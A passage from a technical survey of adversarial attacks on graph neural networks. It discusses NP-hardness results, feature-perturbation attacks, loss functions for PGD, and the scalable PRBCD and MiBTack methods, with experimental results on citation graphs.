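*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives an explicit reduction in which every flip uses the same share of the budget. It starts from set cover, the problem of choosing $b$ sets from a collection so that together they contain every item. The construction has one node per set, one node per item, an edge wherever a set contains an item, and a target with no edges. The attacker may link the target to $b$ of the set nodes. To change the target's two-step neighbourhood as much as possible, the attacker has to choose sets that together cover as many items as possible. The flips interact here, because an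 item that two chosen sets share counts only once. The objective, however, is the change in the neighbourhood, so concluding anything about misclassification would take a further step.

*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with Wang and colleagues' paper, also argues for NP-hardness, but for attacks on explainers, which are programs that pick out the edges behind a GNN's prediction. These attacks have to leave the prediction correct, so the result doesn't transfer to attacks that aim at misclassification. The paper also calls finding the optimal perturbation in polynomial time "impossible". That is true only if P differs from NP, which nearly everyone believes but nobody has proved.

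The result closest to the usual problem is in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025). They state that when an attacker can insert or delete a limited number of edges, the problem is NP-complete even for one fixed GNN, by an argument similar to known ones for ordinary feedforward networks. Strictly, the problem in NP is deciding whether a successful attack exists, since anyone can check a proposed attack by running the network, and deciding whether a node is safe from all attacks is the complementary problem.

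A nonlinear network can make the problem hard even without costs. Two ReLU units can compute how far the sum of the neighbours' features is from a number $T$, one unit for an excess and the other for a shortfall. If all features are whole numbers and the network changes its answer only when that distance is less than one half, the attacker has to find neighbours whose features add up to exactly $T$. This is the subset-sum problem, another classic NP-hard problem. A gradient is almost no help here, because a selection whose sum differs from $T$ by 1 may share no edges with one whose sum is exactly $T$. Lu and colleagues' definition covers networks that take the sum, maximum or mean over incoming edges of a directed graph. The GCN weights its neighbours by degree on an undirected graph, so their theorem does not cover it as stated, although this difference is no reason to expect an easier problem.

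## Mathematical results on changes to node features

### Continuous features

Many node features can take intermediate values, unlike an edge, which is either present or absent. In Pubmed, each paper has a weight for each of 500 words, and the weight rises with the word's frequency in the paper and falls with its frequency in the whole collection. Changing a weight from 0.05 to 0.06 still gives a valid input, though a real attacker would have to write a text that produces the new weight. PGD can therefore change such features directly, and the attacker submits the result of the last step without sampling.

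Let $R = X' - X$ be the change to the feature matrix. A common budget limits its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, to a number $\delta$. The attacker repeats

$$R \leftarrow \Pi_\delta\!\left(R + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_X L}{\lVert \nabla_X L\rVert_F}\right), \qquad \Pi_\delta(Q) = Q\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\delta}{\lVert Q\rVert_F}\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss he wants to raise. The permitted changes form a ball around zero, and the nearest point of a ball lies on the straight line to its centre, so the projection just shrinks $Q$ until it fits. No bisection is necessary. With a limit of 2, proposed changes of 3 and 4 become 1.2 and 1.6. Had the budget limited the sum of the changes, as it does for edges, the projection would have subtracted 2.5 from both and left 0.5 and 1.5. Shrinking never sets an entry to zero, so feature PGD tends to make tiny changes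 to a huge number of entries.

The projection depends on the norm. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) states the limit for a general norm, $\lVert R\rVert_p \le \delta$, and trains a second network to generate the perturbation instead of taking gradient steps. If the budget caps each entry separately, the attacker clips each entry. *MUGEN* (2026), a method for altering graphs so that models learn little from them, sets the cap for feature $j$ at $\rho\sigma_j$, in proportion to that feature's spread, with $\rho$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Without such scaling, how strict a budget is for a feature depends on the feature's units. Expressing a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its values by 100 and makes the same $\delta$ a hundred times stricter for that feature.

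### Binary features and integrated gradients

The word features in Cora and Citeseer are 0 or 1, so the attacker relaxes them in the same way as edges. The attacker uses a matrix $S$ with entries between 0 and 1, sets $X' = X + (\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top - 2X)\circ S$, and then projects and samples. Cora has 3,880,564 feature entries, slightly more than its number of node pairs.

For the simplified GCN without a ReLU, where each word contributes separately to the score, none of this is necessary. Zügner and colleagues derive the gradient of the gap between a rival class $c$ and the true class $y$ at target $t$:

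$$g_{ui} = [\hat A^2]_{tu}\,(W_{ic} - W_{iy}).$$

The attacker sorts the usable entries by size and flips as many of the largest as the budget allows, then repeats this for each rival class and keeps the best result. This procedure finds the exact optimum for word changes in the simplified network, but no exact method is known for edge changes.

With a ReLU, the gradient at the present value can be badly wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, give the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x=0$. They take the gradient there to be 0, yet raising $x$ to 1 raises the output by 1. Their remedy is integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan and colleagues developed in 2017 to explain the predictions of neural networks. If $F(x)$ is the output as one entry goes from 0 to 1 while everything else stays fixed, then

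$$F(1) - F(0) = \int_0^1 F'(\alpha)\,d\alpha \approx \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} F'\!\left(\frac km\right).$$

The average slope along the path equals the effect of the flip. For $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, the slope at 0 is 0, but flipping $x$ from 0 to 1 increases $F$ by 0.5. Averaging the slope over 20 points gives 0.5, while averaging over 3 points gives 0.67.

This is unnecessary for a single entry, since running the network once on the flipped input gives $F(1)$ exactly. Moving all entries together saves computation, because $m$ backward passes then score every possible flip. Wu and colleagues score deletions along a path between the present matrix and an all-zero matrix, and additions along a path between the present matrix and an all-one matrix. These scores are not exact. If the output is $ab$ and both words are absent, adding either one alone does not change the output, but the joint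 path to $(1,1)$ gives each a score of 1/2. This may help an attacker who can add both words but mislead one who can add only one. The path for additions also leads towards a matrix in which every paper contains every word, where the network's gradients may have little to do with its behaviour on real papers.

Wu and colleagues compared plain and integrated gradients in a saliency attack, which ranks entries by their effect on the class scores, on 100 random nodes per graph. After the attack with plain gradients, the retrained GCN still classified 4 nodes correctly on Cora, 6 on Citeseer and 4 on a graph of political blogs. With integrated gradients, it classified 0, 1 and 1 correctly. The improvement is consistent but small, because the attack with plain gradients already caused nearly every node to be misclassified. The attack could also change edges, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit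 for features.

### A closed-form attack

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, solve a version of the continuous problem without any iteration. They take a GCN with $L$ layers and no nonlinearities, whose class scores are $\hat A^L X W$, where $W$ is the product of all the weight matrices. A feature change $R$ then changes the scores by $\hat A^L R W$, and they look for the largest such change:

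$$\max_R\ \lVert \hat A^L R\, W \rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert R\rVert_F \le \delta.$$

The spectral norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The solution is

$$R^* = \delta\, v\, w^\top, \qquad v_i = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde d_i}{\sum_j \tilde d_j}},$$

where $\tilde d_i$ counts the self-link, as before, and $w$ is the leading left singular vector of $W$, the combination of features that the weights amplify most. All nodes change in the same direction $w$. A paper with 15 links changes twice as much as a paper with 3, because $\sqrt{16} = 2\sqrt 4$.

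Mafi and colleagues prove this by expanding $R$ in the eigenvectors of $\hat A$ and bounding the sum with Weyl's inequality. A shorter argument reaches the same result. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and the spectral norm of $R$ is at most its Frobenius norm, so the objective can't exceed $\lVert\hat A\rVert_2^L\,\delta\,\lVert W\rVert_2$. A perturbation reaches this limit if it lines up with the directions that $\hat A$ and $W$ stretch most. For $\hat A$, that direction follows from one line of algebra:

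$$\sum_j \frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}}\sqrt{\tilde d_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i}}\sum_j \tilde A_{ij} = \sqrt{\tilde d_i}.$$

The averaging step leaves a pattern proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$ unchanged and, on a connected graph, shrinks every pattern orthogonal to that one. The largest possible change is therefore $\delta\lVert W\rVert_2$ for any number of layers.

The theorem is correct, but it does not establish an optimal attack on a real network. $R^*$ maximizes the size of the change in scores rather than the number of errors. It moves the scores of all nodes in the same direction, so a node becomes harder to misclassify if that direction favours its true class. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can alter every node. For an attacker who controls only some nodes, Mafi and colleagues apply the same pattern to those nodes alone and do not claim that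 the result is optimal.

On binary features, the solution makes fractional changes that can't be carried out by adding or removing words. A budget of $\delta = 10$ is enough to add or remove 100 words, since each flip adds 1 to the squared norm. Spread over all of Cora's feature entries, the same budget gives a typical change of 0.005 per entry.

The optimum of the linear problem is not an upper bound for the real network, which has ReLUs. Mafi and colleagues state that it is, on the grounds that a ReLU never enlarges differences. For a counterexample, take one node with one feature $x$ and two hidden units, with first-layer weights 1 and −1 and second-layer weights 1 and 1. With ReLUs the output is $|x|$, so adding the feature changes it by 1. Without them the output is $x - x = 0$, so the supposed bound is 0. A valid bound for a two-layer GCN is $\delta\,\lVert W^{(0)}\rVert_2\,\lVert W^{(1)}\rVert_2$,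 which can be much larger than $\delta\,\lVert W^{(0)}W^{(1)}\rVert_2$.

### How well the closed form works

Mafi and colleagues tested the attack on ordinary two-layer GCNs with ReLUs, trying both signs of $R^*$ and keeping the better one. The table gives the drop in accuracy at $\delta = 10$ for this attack, a single gradient step, and 40 steps of PGD, in percentage points averaged over five runs.

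| Graph | Features | Accuracy before (%) | Closed form | One gradient step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | binary | 82.6 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| Citeseer | binary | 74.6 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | continuous | 85.5 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| Pubmed | continuous | 86.1 | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

On all four graphs, the closed form did between half and three quarters as much damage as PGD, likely because PGD can push each node towards its own closest rival class. On three small graphs of web pages, however, the closed form beat the better gradient attack by 6.5 to 11.9 points on average. The GCN misclassified 38 to 60 percent of those pages before any attack, and PGD's results varied widely between runs. Mafi and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of 2.2 to 2.3 for these graphs. Their proof gives exactly 1 for a symmetric $\hat A$, so this experiment must have used a different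 matrix, perhaps one built from one-way hyperlinks.

Mafi and colleagues tested what the attack depends on by replacing one factor at a time with a random vector. With the degree pattern and a random feature direction, accuracy on Cora stayed at 82.6 percent. With the right feature direction and a random pattern over nodes, it fell only to 81.1 percent, and with both factors intact it fell to 65.4 percent. The second test overstates the importance of degrees, because a random pattern has random signs, which cancel when neighbours are averaged. Compared with a uniform pattern, which changes all nodes equally, weighting by degree gained only 3 to 10 points. Most of the damage therefore comes from moving all nodes in the same direction.

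The attack needs no gradient computation, but as derived it isn't black-box, because $w$ comes from the victim's weights. An attacker who knows only the degrees achieves nothing, but could take $w$ from a surrogate model. On the two graphs with continuous features, perturbations computed from one GCN did 97 to 104 percent as much damage to four other GNN architectures. On Cora and Citeseer, they did 20 to 73 percent as much, compared with 64 to 92 percent for PGD.

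Mafi and colleagues also derive a version for a single target node and round it to whole-word changes. They attacked 40 correctly classified nodes in each of five runs. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker could change only the target's own words.

| Attack | Cora, 1 word | Cora, 5 words | Citeseer, 1 word | Citeseer, 5 words | Time per Cora target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
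| Closed form | 13.0 | 23.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 5 ms |
| Nettack | 8.0 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 352 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 154 s |

The closed form's lead over Nettack can't come from the new theory. In the targeted version, the score for changing word $i$ at node $u$ is proportional to $[\hat A^2]_{tu}(W_{ic} - W_{iy})$, the gradient that Zügner and colleagues had already derived for Nettack in 2018. With the same weights and permitted words, both attacks would choose the same first word. The lead must come from differences in set-up, such as Nettack's co-occurrence rule for new words or the weights each attack used. On Cora with five words, the lead is 7 attacks out of 200. The integrated-gradient attack averaged over only 3 points, while Wu and colleagues used 20 in their own illustration and more for nodes with low margins.

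### Feature changes compared with edge changes

Wang and colleagues write that feature attacks are "significantly less effective" than edge attacks, citing Zügner and colleagues. Zügner and colleagues plotted the simplified GCN's loss on Cora against the number of changes, counting each changed word or edge as one change. Edge changes raised the loss more than word changes did. Using both worked best and misled the target after about three changes. Wu and colleagues also found that feature changes alone generally failed to change a target's predicted class. When they let Nettack use both kinds of change on one Cora-ML paper, it deleted one link, added two and changed no words.

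The results for single targets also suggest that changing edges is more effective than changing words. In Mafi and colleagues' test, changing five words fooled a GCN on 13 to 23 percent of Cora targets, whereas changing one edge was enough for 26 to 32 percent in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. The figures are only roughly comparable because the target nodes and the training of the models differed. But the advantage of edges is more convincing because the edge attackers had only a surrogate model, while the closed-form word attack used the victim's own weights.

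Wu and colleagues attribute the stronger effect of edge changes to the averaging of neighbours' features, because an edge affects all features at once, but a changed word affects only one. If an attacker links the target to a paper with twenty words, all twenty enter the target's average, and the existing neighbours have less weight in it. If the attack budget counts an edge and a word as one unit each, the attacker can therefore add twenty words to the average with one unit by adding an edge.

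With a larger budget, feature attacks can lower accuracy sharply. *GAIM* (2024), an attack that changes only features, cut accuracy to 24.5 percent on average over Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed by altering 5 percent of the nodes, with at most 2 percent of the features changed at each. This budget is hard to compare with an edge budget of 5 percent of the edges, because on Cora it allows about 3,900 feature changes, compared with 271 edge flips. The Frobenius budget is even harder to compare, since PGD's 76-point drop on Cora-ML can involve small changes to every feature of every paper, while edges in an unweighted graph can only be added or removed.

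Even two feature attacks with the same nominal budget may not be comparable. Mafi and colleagues report that $\delta = 10$ cut an undefended model's accuracy on Cora from 82.7 to 16.0 percent in an experiment on training GCNs to resist their attack. In the ablation, the same $\delta$ cut accuracy only to 65.4 percent. The models had different training sets, but a difference in feature scaling could also produce such a gap. A paper with 16 words has a feature vector of length 4 if each word counts as 1, but of length 1/4 if the entries are rescaled to sum to one, as is common. The same $\delta$ is then 16 times as large relative to the features.

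The common claim therefore holds for citation graphs with binary features when changing a word counts the same as changing an edge. For an attacker, the two changes are not equally difficult. He can rewrite his own profile as often as he likes, while a link may require another person's consent. On a network where strangers accept most requests, adding a link may still be easier.

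## Experiments with full access to a fixed model

### The first results with projected gradient descent

Xu and colleagues first tested PGD on a GCN whose weights they knew and kept fixed. They trained the network on 140 labelled papers from Cora and 120 from Citeseer, let the attacker add or remove edges up to 5 percent of the graph's original edge count, and counted errors on 1,000 test papers. The table gives the misclassification rate in percent, averaged over five train-test splits.

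| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, margin loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

DICE randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes. The greedy attack uses gradients to choose which edges to flip and never reverses a flip. Zügner and Günnemann designed Meta-Self, a version of Metattack, for poisoning, so its weaker result on a fixed model is unsurprising.

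Each attack on Cora could make up to 271 flips. Random flips of links between fields lowered the GCN's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, while PGD lowered it by 9.8 points, so nearly all the damage comes from choosing the right pairs. The attack loss is summed over all 2,708 papers. If accuracy fell as much on papers outside the test set as on those in it, PGD produced about 265 new errors, or roughly one per flip.

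Each increase in the attack budget adds less error than the one before. In a second set of runs on Cora, PGD with the cross-entropy loss raised the error from 18.1 to 27.9 percent with a budget of 5 percent of the edges. Budgets of 10, 15 and 20 percent raised it to 32.7, 36.7 and 40.2 percent, so the first 5 percent added almost three times as much error as the last.

The attacker in these experiments knew the model's weights but not the true labels of the test papers. Xu and colleagues instead used labels predicted by a separately trained model. When a predicted label is wrong, the attacker pushes the paper away from a wrong class and may even cause the attacked model to classify it correctly, so an attacker with the true labels could probably do somewhat better.

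The reported standard deviations, 0.1 to 0.5 points for the attacks and models in the table, look too small for five random splits. Drawing a different 1,000 test papers from Cora would by itself move the error rate by about one point, so the splits may have overlapped heavily. This matters little for the ranking of the attacks if they were all tested on the same splits, but it makes the absolute error rates less certain than they appear.

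### Why the choice of loss matters

Xu and colleagues found that neither of their two losses was clearly better. Cross-entropy was ahead by 0.2 points on Cora, and the margin loss was ahead by 1.1 points on Citeseer. Two years later, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues argued in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that both losses are poor choices for a global attack.

Take a network with two classes, and let $m$ be a node's margin, computed from the scores before the softmax. The attacker wants to raise one of these losses:

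$$L_{\text{CE}} = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad L_{\text{CW}} = \min(-m,\,0), \qquad L_{\tanh} = \tanh(-m).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy. $L_{\text{CW}}$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss, named after the inventors of an attack on image classifiers. It corresponds to Xu and colleagues' margin loss with $\kappa = 0$, except that they computed theirs from probabilities. $L_{\tanh}$ is the tanh margin, which Geisler and colleagues proposed. The size of a loss's slope at a node determines how strongly a gradient step affects that node.

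| Margin | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (already misclassified) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.50 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 (safely correct) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |

Suppose each of the three nodes has one candidate edge, all three edges would lower their node's margin equally fast, and the budget is 1. After one step of size 1 from zero, the cross-entropy attack gives the edges values of $(0.95,\ 0.50,\ 0.05)$. The projection subtracts about 0.23 from each entry and leaves $(0.73,\ 0.27,\ 0)$. Almost three quarters of the budget goes to a node that the network already misclassifies, where it can't produce a new error. With the tanh margin, more than 99 percent goes to the node on the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack spends nothing on the misclassified node. If its slope on the boundary is counted as 1, it splits the budget evenly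 between the node on the boundary and the one that needs a much larger change to be misclassified.

Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on a directed version of Pubmed, where each changed edge affects exactly one node, to see which nodes the attack used its budget on. With a budget of 1 percent of the edges, an attack that maximized cross-entropy used much of it on nodes that were already misclassified. In several such experiments, accuracy fell during the first iterations and then climbed back almost to its clean value while the cross-entropy kept rising, so the loss alone gave a misleading picture of the attack's success. The effect was weaker in deeper networks on undirected graphs, where each edge touches two nodes and its influence spreads further.

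They also prove when a loss leads to the best attack. They assume that the attacked nodes don't influence one another, and that the number of flips needed to misclassify a node depends only on its margin and grows with it. Since every new error counts the same, the attacker should target correctly classified nodes in order of increasing margin until the budget runs out. Replacing any of these nodes with one that has a larger margin can't increase the number of errors. A loss produces this order if its slope is zero for misclassified nodes and, among correctly classified nodes, steepest near the decision boundary. Cross-entropy violates the first condition, and the Carlini-Wagner loss violates the second.

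The assumptions are strong, since many nodes in citation graphs share neighbours, but the assumption about margins fits the weakest nodes well. On Cora-ML, one flip was always enough for the 22.9 percent of nodes with the lowest margins.

The masked cross-entropy, which averages the cross-entropy over the nodes that are still correctly classified, satisfies both conditions for two classes. It greatly improved greedy attacks but barely helped PGD. Geisler and colleagues attribute PGD's small gain to its projection step. Suppose an edge reaches a fraction of 0.6 and its node becomes misclassified. The node's slope drops to zero, so the fraction stops growing, but each later projection still subtracts the same amount from it as from every other entry. The fraction shrinks until the node is correctly classified again and the slope returns, so the node hovers around the boundary until the attack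 stops. The tanh margin avoids this because its slope fades only once the node is well past the boundary. At a margin of −0.5, the slope is still 0.79. Greedy attacks don't need this safety distance because they flip whole edges, which later steps don't shrink.

The table shows the accuracy of a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, in percent. Its accuracy before the attack was 82.7%. Geisler and colleagues computed these perturbations on a plain GCN.

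| Loss | Greedy, 5% of edges | PGD, 5% | Greedy, 10% | PGD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.1 | 76.7 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 75.7 | 78.4 | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 71.3 | 76.0 | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| Tanh margin | 71.7 | 72.6 | 65.3 | 66.2 |

With a budget of 5 percent of the edges, replacing cross-entropy with the tanh margin increased PGD's damage from 6.0 to 10.1 points. The relative gain was larger at small budgets, with the tanh margin doing 2.5 times as much damage as cross-entropy at 1 percent but only 1.4 times as much at 25 percent, probably because an attacker with many flips soon runs out of easy nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, a larger graph, another loss that pushes harder on confident nodes did slightly more damage than the tanh margin at budgets above 7.5 percent.

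These numbers also weaken one of Xu and colleagues' conclusions. In their experiments PGD beat greedy selection by 2.8 points on Cora, which they presented as evidence for optimising all flips together. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments PGD leads by 0.4 to 1.6 points when both attacks use cross-entropy, but trails by 0.9 points when both use the tanh margin. With the best loss for each, greedy selection leads by 1.3 and 2.1 points. The graphs and training procedures differ, so the original result may well hold for its own setting. But on a plain GCN the loss matters more than the choice between PGD and greedy selection. Geisler and colleagues conclude that the gradient at whole edges predicts the effect of a flip very well in such a network, but they found that this was not true for some other architectures.

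*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) later used the tanh margin for both PGD and PRBCD. White-box results from before 2021, including Xu and colleagues' own, therefore probably understate what PGD can do with the same budget.

### The memory needed for every pair of nodes

PGD has to store a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes. This is easy for Cora, which has 3.7 million pairs, but ogbn-arxiv, whose nodes are 169,343 papers, has about 14.3 billion. Storing one four-byte number per pair for ogbn-arxiv takes 57 GB. Geisler and colleagues give 115 GB because they count each pair in both directions.

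The attack needs several times more memory, since backpropagation must also store the gradient, the normalised matrix and other intermediate results. Geisler and colleagues put the requirement at about 20 GB for Pubmed, whose full adjacency matrix takes only 1.6 GB, and extrapolate to about 1 TB for ogbn-arxiv. The graphics card they used for most experiments had 11 GB.

A list of the edges in ogbn-arxiv takes only 23 MB, and a GCN can run on such a list. But the attacker mainly wants to add edges, and finding the most harmful one to add requires gradients for node pairs that aren't on the list.

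### PRBCD step by step

PRBCD keeps the relaxation and projection of PGD but optimizes over only a block of $b$ node pairs at a time.

1. The attacker draws $b$ pairs at random and sets each of their flip variables to a tiny positive number. All other pairs count as zero. Drawing without repeats is slow on a graphics card, so Geisler and colleagues allow repeats and delete the duplicates.
2. He runs the GNN on the graph with these fractional flips, computes the gradient for the $b$ variables only, and takes a step that raises the loss.
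3. He projects the result onto the budget, exactly as in PGD. The subtraction pushes many weak candidates down to zero.
4. He discards the pairs at zero. If fewer than half of the block are at zero, he discards the lowest values until half of the block is free.
5. He fills the free places with newly drawn pairs and returns to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of iterations he stops drawing new pairs and refines the remaining block with shrinking steps.
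7. He turns the fractions into whole edges. One candidate consists of the largest fractions, as many as the budget allows, and the others come from random draws within the budget. He keeps the one that does the most damage.

The projection removes only weak candidates, so good flips stay in the block while the others are replaced. The block size $b$ has to exceed the budget.

Geisler and colleagues also describe a greedy version, GR-BCD, which flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block. It can work with smaller blocks but rarely undoes a flip. When they attacked a GCN on Cora-ML directly, GR-BCD was slightly stronger up to a budget of 10 percent of the edges, where it lowered accuracy to 61.9 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for PRBCD. At 50 percent, PRBCD was stronger, lowering accuracy to 30.9 percent compared with 33.3 percent for GR-BCD. The ability to undo flips therefore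 helped only at budgets that few real attackers would have.

### What random blocks miss

On a small graph, the blocks cover almost all node pairs over the course of the attack. For Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues used a block of 1 million pairs, a quarter of the total, and renewed it hundreds of times. At a budget of 10 percent, PRBCD reduced accuracy to 64.5 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for ordinary PGD.

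On ogbn-arxiv, their block of 10 million pairs covers only 0.07 percent of all possible pairs. An attacker who replaces between half and all of the block in each of 400 iterations examines between 13 and 24 percent of all pairs. Later experiments covered a smaller share of the pairs. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, a block of 3 million pairs and 400 iterations cover at most about 8 percent. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) includes an attack on the same graph with a block of 1 million pairs and 200 iterations, which cover at most 1.4 percent.

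An attack can succeed without considering most node pairs if harmful pairs are plentiful, as they probably are in a citation graph. An attacker can link a paper on one topic to any of thousands of papers on another, and many of these links will do similar damage, so missing the best one weakens the attack only slightly. Geisler and colleagues found that block size hardly mattered over a wide range on small graphs but had a stronger influence on larger ones, where more iterations could make up for a small block. The results on large graphs are therefore more likely to fall short of what ordinary PGD would achieve given enough memory.

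### Results on large graphs

PRBCD used far less memory, needing 4.3 GB on ogbn-arxiv instead of the estimated terabyte and 0.9 GB on Pubmed instead of 20 GB. The running time is less clear. Geisler and colleagues write that training a GCN on ogbn-arxiv and attacking it took less than two minutes in total, but they also list 1.55 seconds per iteration, which comes to 13 minutes for the attack's 500 iterations. They explain that the listed times include preparation and postprocessing. In either case, anyone with an ordinary graphics card and the victim's weights could run the attack.

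The largest graph in their global attacks was ogbn-products, with 2.4 million products and about 62 million edges between them. Training an ordinary three-layer GCN on this graph takes nearly 30 GB of memory, so they used a 32 GB card and saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when necessary. Flipping about 2 percent of the edges pushed accuracy below 60 percent, the level of a network that uses only the features and ignores all edges. But 2 percent of this graph is more than a million edges, and nobody could change that many unnoticed, so the result shows how sensitive the network is but little about what a plausible attacker could do.

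An attack on a single node is more realistic, and it scales further because the attacker only needs to consider links to the target. Geisler and colleagues attacked single papers in Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes, where a full table of node pairs would take 49 million GB. The victim model was PPRGo, a GNN for very large graphs. It takes one weighted average over the nodes that a random walk from the target visits most often, instead of averaging over neighbours layer by layer. Changing the target's links also changes these weights, so Geisler and colleagues derived a formula that updates them without recomputing the walk for the whole graph.

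With a budget equal to a quarter of the target's links, the attack succeeded against about 90 percent of the targets. It took 30 iterations of about 15 seconds each and used less than 3 GB of GPU memory. The block contained 2,500 candidate neighbours, so the attacker considered at most 75,000 of the 111 million papers that could have been linked to the target, or 0.07 percent. This is good evidence that harmful edges are abundant, although it comes from a single run.

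The table gives the success rate, in percent, of the single-node attack on a GCN. The budget is a share of the target's number of links, and Geisler and colleagues chose only targets whose budget allowed at least one flip.

| Graph | 25% of the target's links | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 38 | 65 | 96 |
| Citeseer | 42 | 66 | 85 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 92 | 100 | 100 |

The attacks succeeded most easily on nodes in ogbn-arxiv, the largest of the three graphs. A likely reason is that the attacker can choose from 169,342 possible neighbours instead of two or three thousand, and so has a better chance of finding one with extreme features. ogbn-arxiv also describes each paper with 128 continuous numbers, while the other two graphs use thousands of word entries.

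PRBCD gives an upper bound on a network's accuracy under the worst attack. Geisler and colleagues state that it does not guarantee how close this bound is to the true value.

### How few edges a single node needs

A success rate at a fixed budget hides large differences between nodes. On Cora-ML, a budget of half the target's links was too small for a third of the targets and may have been more than enough for many others. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, turn the problem around and look for the smallest number of flips that changes a given node's label:

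$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad m(\delta) < 0, \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}^N.$$

Here $\delta$ marks the flipped links of the target, $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ counts them, and $m(\delta)$ is the target's margin after the flips. The attack now minimizes the number of flips instead of limiting it with a budget, and the network's output appears in the constraint instead of the objective. PGD can't solve this problem directly because it would have to project onto the set of perturbations that fool the GNN, which has no simple shape.

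The MiBTack attack alternates between perturbing the graph under the current budget $\Delta$ and adjusting that budget. It takes a PGD step, turns every non-zero entry of the perturbation into a whole edge flip, and tests the model on the resulting graph. If the node is misclassified, MiBTack lowers the budget by a small percentage, but by at least one edge. If the attack fails, it raises the budget in the same way. The search crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, with shrinking steps, and keeps the smallest budget that worked.

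Unlike Xu and colleagues' projection, MiBTack's subtracts the $(\Delta+1)$-th largest entry from all entries and clips, so that at most $\Delta$ stay positive. For the earlier example $(0.9,\ 0.7,\ 0.3,\ -0.1)$ and a budget of 1, it subtracts 0.7 and gets $(0.2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$, where Xu and colleagues' projection gives $(0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0)$. Only one candidate is left, so the result needs no sampling. However, every step resets the runner-up to zero, erasing its progress.

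The starting direction also matters because a gradient step on the margin pushes the node towards the wrong class that currently has the highest score. With seven classes, reaching a different wrong class may take fewer edge changes. MiBTack first tries one step towards each wrong class, then starts in the direction that lowers the margin most.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 random test nodes per graph, flipping only the target's own links. MiBTack made the GCN misclassify all of them, as did a greedy attack that kept adding flips until it succeeded. The table gives the total number of flips for all 250 targets.

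| Graph | Greedy | MiBTack without the special start | MiBTack | MiBTack, flips per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 364 | 330 | 1.3 |
| Citeseer | 484 | 459 | 444 | 1.8 |
| Pubmed | 357 | 353 | 348 | 1.4 |
| Polblogs | 2,038 | 1,967 | 1,961 | 7.8 |

On the three citation graphs, the attack needed fewer than two edge flips per target on average. The 250 Cora targets took 330 flips in total. If each needed at least one, then at least 170 of them (68 percent) needed exactly one. Some targets were probably misclassified before the attack, however. If 18 percent were, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and these needed no flips, then at least 80 of the remaining 205 (39 percent) needed exactly one. Both percentages are higher than the 26 to 32 percent that Ngo and colleagues measured on Cora with one edge per target. The attackers in that study had access only to a surrogate model,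 and the targets included well-linked nodes by design, so knowledge of the weights may explain only part of the difference.

Polblogs, a network of political blogs, is much denser than Cora, and its nodes needed about six times as many flips. This fits the example of the paper with thirty neighbours, where one false link had almost no effect. Polblogs also has only two classes, so each node has only one possible wrong class, and the special start saved only 6 of 1,967 flips.

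MiBTack needs only modestly fewer flips than greedy selection: 14 percent fewer on Cora, 8 percent on Citeseer, and less than 4 percent on the other two graphs. The comparison with PGD and PRBCD is unfair because Zhang and colleagues gave both attacks a fixed budget equal to the target's number of links, and nothing in a fixed-budget attack rewards using fewer flips. This exaggerates MiBTack's advantage over them, although they also missed some targets despite using more than twice as many flips on Cora. Zhang and colleagues dismiss a search over budgets as too slow. On Cora, however, an attacker who ran PRBCD with a budget of one, then two, then three would seldom need many runs if it found perturbations about as small as MiBTack's. Such a comparison would show whether MiBTack's moving budget finds better edges or merely stops earlier.

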